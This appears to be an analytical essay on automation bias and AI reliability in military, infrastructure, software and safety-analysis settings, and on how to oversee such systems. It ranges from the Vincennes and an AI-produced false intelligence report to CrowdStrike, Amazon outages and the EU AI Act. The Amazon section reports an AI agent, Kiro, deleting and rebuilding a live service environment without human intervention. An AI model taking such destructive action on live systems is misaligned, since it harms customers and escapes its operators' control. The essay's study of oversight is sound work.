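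In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though the ship's Aegis combat system had correct data on the aircraft. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

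The Navy's own investigation suggests a less deliberate mistake than the one Kahn and colleagues describe, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. The crew had heard a warning that fighters might support the boats, and under stress they saw what they expected. The data were correct but easy to misread. An operator checking the aircraft's identity had left his cursor over the airport, so he probably picked up a military code from an aircraft there. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller ones and compare the numbers themselves.

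Three men would probably have survived if the Patriot crews had trusted their system less, and the 290 people killed by the *Vincennes* would probably have survived if its crew had relied more on their system's record of the flight. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both crews needed a second source of information that didn't share the first one's mistake. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a frigate near the *Vincennes*, had looked at the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

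### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a more recent case. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.

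On this account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts that officials looked at the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation, found the mistake and called the operation off.

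Much of this remains unconfirmed. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Nobody has explained publicly how the officials found the error. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment. One source's claim that the false report "almost started a war" is a judgement about what China would have done. A boarding party might have found harmless cargo and left, causing a diplomatic row rather than a war.

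If the account is right, the second use of AI was as dangerous as the first. Officers usually assume that somebody has weighed the evidence behind a standard report. This report had the usual format, but apparently nobody had weighed the evidence, so readers had less reason to check it and no way of seeing that they should. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford. She says bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the sources.

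People had more time in this case than in the 1979 alarm, because the ship took far longer to become an emergency than a missile would. NORAD's officers checked the raw data within minutes because their procedures required it, whereas here the decisive check came when aircraft were already flying. Officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-produced information before commanders act on it. According to Ynetnews, one of CNN's sources also said that AI had produced false intelligence at other times, but did not say how many.

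There is even less evidence about the role of AI in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. American aircraft hit the school on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Pentagon investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, or whether people working without AI would have used the same old imagery.

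Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate both cases. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, says professional standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains errors generated by AI. No organisation can promise that, so it would be more realistic to require checkers to trace every claim that could lead to military action back to its source, and to measure how often they catch planted errors.

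The Pentagon currently falls short of what the high-reliability researchers saw on carriers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some of them were at an early stage. Even so, an organisation that depends on constant attention to error would normally have staffed that office.

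### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is worth having because it rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it is only a statement and includes no way to check whether either country complies.

It also doesn't cover where the humans get their information. In every nuclear alarm described above, people controlled the weapons, and the danger was that they would believe something false. A president who reads an AI-written summary of an AI-filtered warning would still be making the decision, as the statement requires. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 goes further and commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But a human analyst was also in the loop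 in the Chinese ship case, and passed the error on. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a source told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a person in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire when AI helps choose targets.

The most developed proposal is for regular fail-safe reviews, which independently examine whether a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that future reviews must cover AI not only in the command system but wherever it could shape a nuclear decision, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. It also warns that AI may leave so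 little time for decisions that people have to rely on it to keep up. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it properly, but both assumptions may be wrong for AI.

Such a review could check that officers still have the kind of independent data that was used to identify the 1979 alarm as false. Reviewers could trace a warning from the sensor to the president and look for any point where every route passes through the same AI model, or through models likely to share its errors. People who receive the warning after such a point have no independent check on it, however many of them there are. Reviewers could also feed false reports into an exercise and measure how long people take to find them.

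Sagan's history gives reasons to doubt that the military would review its own warning systems well. Secrecy kept many incidents from people who could have learned from them, and officers had careers to protect. Independent reviewers with full access would help, though they would struggle to publish enough for others to judge their work. They could also examine only their own country's systems. An American review would not have found the fault in the Soviet satellites in 1983. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct its own reviews.

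## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI

People can use a general-purpose model to write a letter, summarise a medical record or operate other software. Aviation and nuclear engineers start with a machine whose job is known, and most of their later steps rely on that knowledge. Whether those steps work for a general-purpose model therefore depends on what people use it for.

A hypothetical water company uses the same model in two ways. In one, the model reads engineers' repair notes and picks out the number of the pump each note is about. In the other, it runs as an agent with access to the control system and instructions to keep the pumps running cheaply.

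### Going through the steps

Engineers begin by stating what the machine has to do. That is easy for the pump numbers but very hard for the agent, because it could save money by running pumps at night, delaying repairs or letting the pressure fall.

Giving a model a narrow task can also make it omit findings it would otherwise report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 invented radiology cases. Each described a small lung growth and a life-threatening condition, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest. When told to report all important findings, the models mentioned the dangerous condition almost every time. When told to evaluate the growth in detail, two models mentioned the danger in less than a tenth of cases and the other two in about half. Although the cases were invented, they exposed a problem that a test of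 how well a model assesses growths would miss. In a trial with 24 cases, a separate AI critic with open-ended instructions restored every omitted finding.

The next step is to classify how severe a failure would be, which depends on where people use the output. In Siddique's example, a robot arm's unexpected movement is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. A model's developer can't know everywhere people will use it, so the organisation using it has to choose the severity class. For an open-ended agent, the class should reflect the worst thing its access would let it do. If the water company's agent can change the chlorine dose, a mistake could poison a town, even if the agent's job is to save electricity.

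The company can measure how often the model misreads pump numbers. If the model correctly reads 30,000 old notes with known answers, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below one in 10,000 for notes like those. An update makes that result outdated, but a computer can repeat the test overnight. The agent's decisions have no known answers to check against, because each situation depends on the weather, the demand for water and the agent's own earlier actions, and experts may disagree about what it should have done. Existing tests of AI agents are far too small to confirm very low failure rates, and frequent updates would cut short any longer test.

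A short conventional program can check that each pump number exists and belongs to the right site. It will miss a wrong number that belongs to another pump at the same site, but it is more independent than a second AI model, which would probably share some of the first model's errors. If a number fails the check, the note goes to a clerk, which is the fail-safe state.

The company can also put fixed limits on the agent's changes to pressure and chlorine. But stopping the agent halfway through a change might leave a valve open, and something has to detect a mistake before the agent can be stopped for it. Detection can be hard because a language model's wrong answers often look as plausible as its right ones.

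Plausible errors are also hard for people to catch. A clerk can check a pump number against the note, and managers can plant errors to measure how many the clerk catches, but the agent's supervisor has no such reference. Pilots and reactor crews practise the failures that engineers expect, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an open-ended agent can fail, so it is hard to design a training course for its supervisor.

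Finally, incident reports have to lead to repairs. When investigators find a faulty aircraft part, they can recommend that every airline replace it. But engineers often can't trace a model's wrong answer to one cause, and retraining the model may change its behaviour elsewhere, so they may have to add a limit or a check around the model instead. Siddique adds that companies keep their incident databases private because of liability and intellectual property, so outsiders rarely learn which hazards an analysis missed.

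The method therefore works fairly well for narrow uses where something simpler can check the output, provided the organisation assesses each use separately and repeats the tests after every update. It fails for open-ended tasks because nobody can measure the failure rate well enough. For these tasks, the organisation can borrow an idea from nuclear regulators, who make designers assume that shared software will fail when it is needed. It would assume that the agent will do the worst thing its access allows, and should grant that access only if something else would keep people safe.

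### One fault in many places

Outside the military, ordinary AI errors could reach catastrophic scale by several routes. None is known to have done so:

| Route | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Many institutions use one model | Ordinary software has failed this way | An AI error that causes mass harm this way |
| AI helps to change critical software | Outages at Amazon | Deaths from a similar error in infrastructure |
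| AI helps with safety analysis | Incomplete and invalid results in studies | An accident from a hazard the AI left out |
| AI checks other software's output | Models accept false reassurance in a laboratory | A serious accident as a result |

The CrowdStrike outage, which AI did not cause, shows how far one faulty update can spread. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* (2024). The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

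CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the company's software. A definition file listed 21 inputs for a certain type of detection rule, but the code supplied only 20. Tests missed this because they allowed the 21st input to match anything, so the software never had to read it. The July update required the 21st input, and the software crashed when it tried to read data that wasn't there. A separate program had checked the update before release, but it missed the error because it used the same definition file and was also written for 21 inputs.

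*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruptions at 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to categorise. The study measured downtime from internet signals, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the update, because many computers kept restarting and technicians had to repair them one at a time. About 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online after six days, and about 99 per cent after ten. The company now releases these updates in stages, so it can stop a release that causes problems on the first group of computers.

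An AI model that runs on its supplier's servers might be easier to repair, since the supplier can restore the old version for every customer at once. But a wrong answer is much harder to notice than a crash. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and an update makes it recommend the wrong dose for a rare kind of patient. Each hospital sees one such patient a month, and the staff miss half of the errors. About 500 patients a month then get the wrong dose, but each hospital gives a wrong dose only once every two months on average and has little reason to suspect the model. A staged release to ten hospitals would probably not reveal the problem either, because together they would see only ten such patients a month. If all the hospitals reported the errors they caught to a shared database, investigators would receive about 17 reports a day.

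The nearest real case may be Epic's flawed sepsis tool, whose weakness probably affected many hospitals, although doctors could also diagnose sepsis without it.

### AI-assisted changes at Amazon

In 2026, the press linked several outages at Amazon to AI-assisted changes, though Amazon disputes much of the coverage. One outage happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) reports that engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes without human intervention. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of a service that shows customers their costs, interrupting the service for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

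Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before managers met to discuss them. Amazon replies that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

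Amazon says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread too far. This explanation is incomplete, because correct advice would have prevented the incident. Checking the advice or limiting what one engineer's mistake could affect might also have prevented it. Even on Amazon's account, the engineer made a commission error like those Skitka's students made.

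The reports do not show that AI-assisted changes are riskier than other changes. If one incident in four involved AI, but engineers used AI for more than a quarter of their changes, then AI-assisted changes had a lower incident rate than the others. Nobody outside Amazon can compare the two rates without knowing how many changes of each kind its engineers made.

Amazon seems to have tightened its checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews of each change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers also needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that Amazon revised its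 guideline for software engineers in October to stress outcomes over the choice of tools. Making engineers answerable for outcomes gives them a reason to check AI advice, but they also need time to do it.

A shop can survive a mistake that takes it offline for six hours, but a similar mistake in a power grid's software could kill people. Grid operators may be more careful about changes, but they would face the same problem if an engineer trusted outdated advice.

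### AI in safety analysis

A mistake in a safety analysis can remove several barriers at once, because engineers don't build protection against a hazard that nobody has listed. In one study that Siddique cites, experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, which tested four leading models, between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. These results are less encouraging than the claim by some suppliers, which Siddique also reports, that AI can reduce the work of certifying a product by 60 to 80 per cent.

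Siddique also compares ways of dividing the work between an engineer and an AI, using invented inputs. Working alone, the engineer finds 85 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, they find only 68 per cent together, partly because managers cut the engineer's time by 40 per cent. If the engineer makes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps, they find 90 per cent.

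This comparison is unfair because it applies the time cut only when the engineer reviews the AI's list, although Siddique says time pressure also applies when the engineer goes first. With the same cut, about 67 per cent of hazards are found when the engineer goes first, which is no better than when the engineer reviews the AI's list. In this model, going first helps only if the engineer keeps more than about 63 per cent of the usual time.

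Siddique wants safety assessors to approve the way people work with an AI as well as the tool itself. Under the existing rules for tools, assessors check whether the output is correct and whether people can catch errors in it. But a list can be incomplete even if every item on it is correct, and an assessor who sees only the finished list can't tell whether anyone searched for what was missing. For the same reason, investigators would find it hard to connect an accident to the AI, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

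### AI checking AI

Programmers also use language models to look for security holes in code. They often give the model notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when these notes are wrong. They gave eleven model configurations code with known security holes, along with repaired versions. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing.

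False reassurance did more damage than false alarms. It reduced the share of real holes that a model found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers but false reassurance in only 28 per cent. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim, it refuted more than three-quarters of the false claims of both kinds, so it could usually recognise false reassurance but often did not check. The effect varied between models, and a few hardly showed it.

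Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. One rewording raised accuracy under false reassurance from 64 to 82 per cent, but on new code the gain was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 per cent. Another model improved by half as much, which could also have been due to chance.

Even with the separate step, deepseek-chat missed about a third of the holes when the notes were falsely reassuring. If an owner assumed that this barrier missed only one hole in 100, more than 30 times as many would get through as they expected. The study used fabricated notes and gave the models each function in isolation, so it doesn't show how often real analysers mislead them.

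### Will liability, insurance and slow adoption limit the danger?

Some people expect ordinary incentives to keep unreliable AI away from dangerous work. Companies that harm people may have to pay damages, insurers may refuse to cover risky uses, and careful industries adopt new technology slowly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader, while Cruise was less careful and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also studied about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques.

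Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. Roytburg cites research by the AI company Anthropic that found AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33 per cent. New EU rules that take effect in December 2026 will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence. Since January, American insurers have also been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business that can't insure a use of AI may avoid that use or go ahead uninsured.

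The CrowdStrike outage suggests that liability does little to limit large failures. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, but CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Even without such a cap, a company can't lose more than it owns, so a firm worth $1 billion has as much to lose from an accident that costs $1 billion as from one that costs $100 billion.

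Slow adoption is a better defence where a regulator has to approve each use, as in aviation and nuclear power. It is weaker where employees can start using a general-purpose model without asking anyone, as the false report about the Chinese ship suggests. An engineer can ask a chatbot about a valve long before the company decides to use AI for valves, so exposure may grow before anyone classifies the risk or adds a barrier.

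### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

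Whether Article 14 applies depends mainly on a system's intended use. The article covers AI intended as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity, but not general-purpose models as such or military AI. Aircraft come under aviation law instead. The water company's agent might count as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people, but the model that reads repair notes probably would not.

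Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

An inspector could verify some of Article 14's requirements by testing the stop button, reading the instructions and checking that the overseers had been trained. Awareness of automation bias is harder to verify and may achieve little, since the students in Skitka's experiment often followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could make mistakes. Article 14 does not set a maximum miss probability or explicitly require anyone to measure the miss probability.

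The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person may add little if both rely on the system's output, as Skitka's two-person crews did with their shared aid.

An organisation could plant errors to measure how often its overseers catch them. For most of the listed uses, however, the Act lets developers assess their own systems before selling them. A developer can show that a person is able to catch a mistake, but how often people catch mistakes in normal work also depends on the customer's staffing, training and workload.
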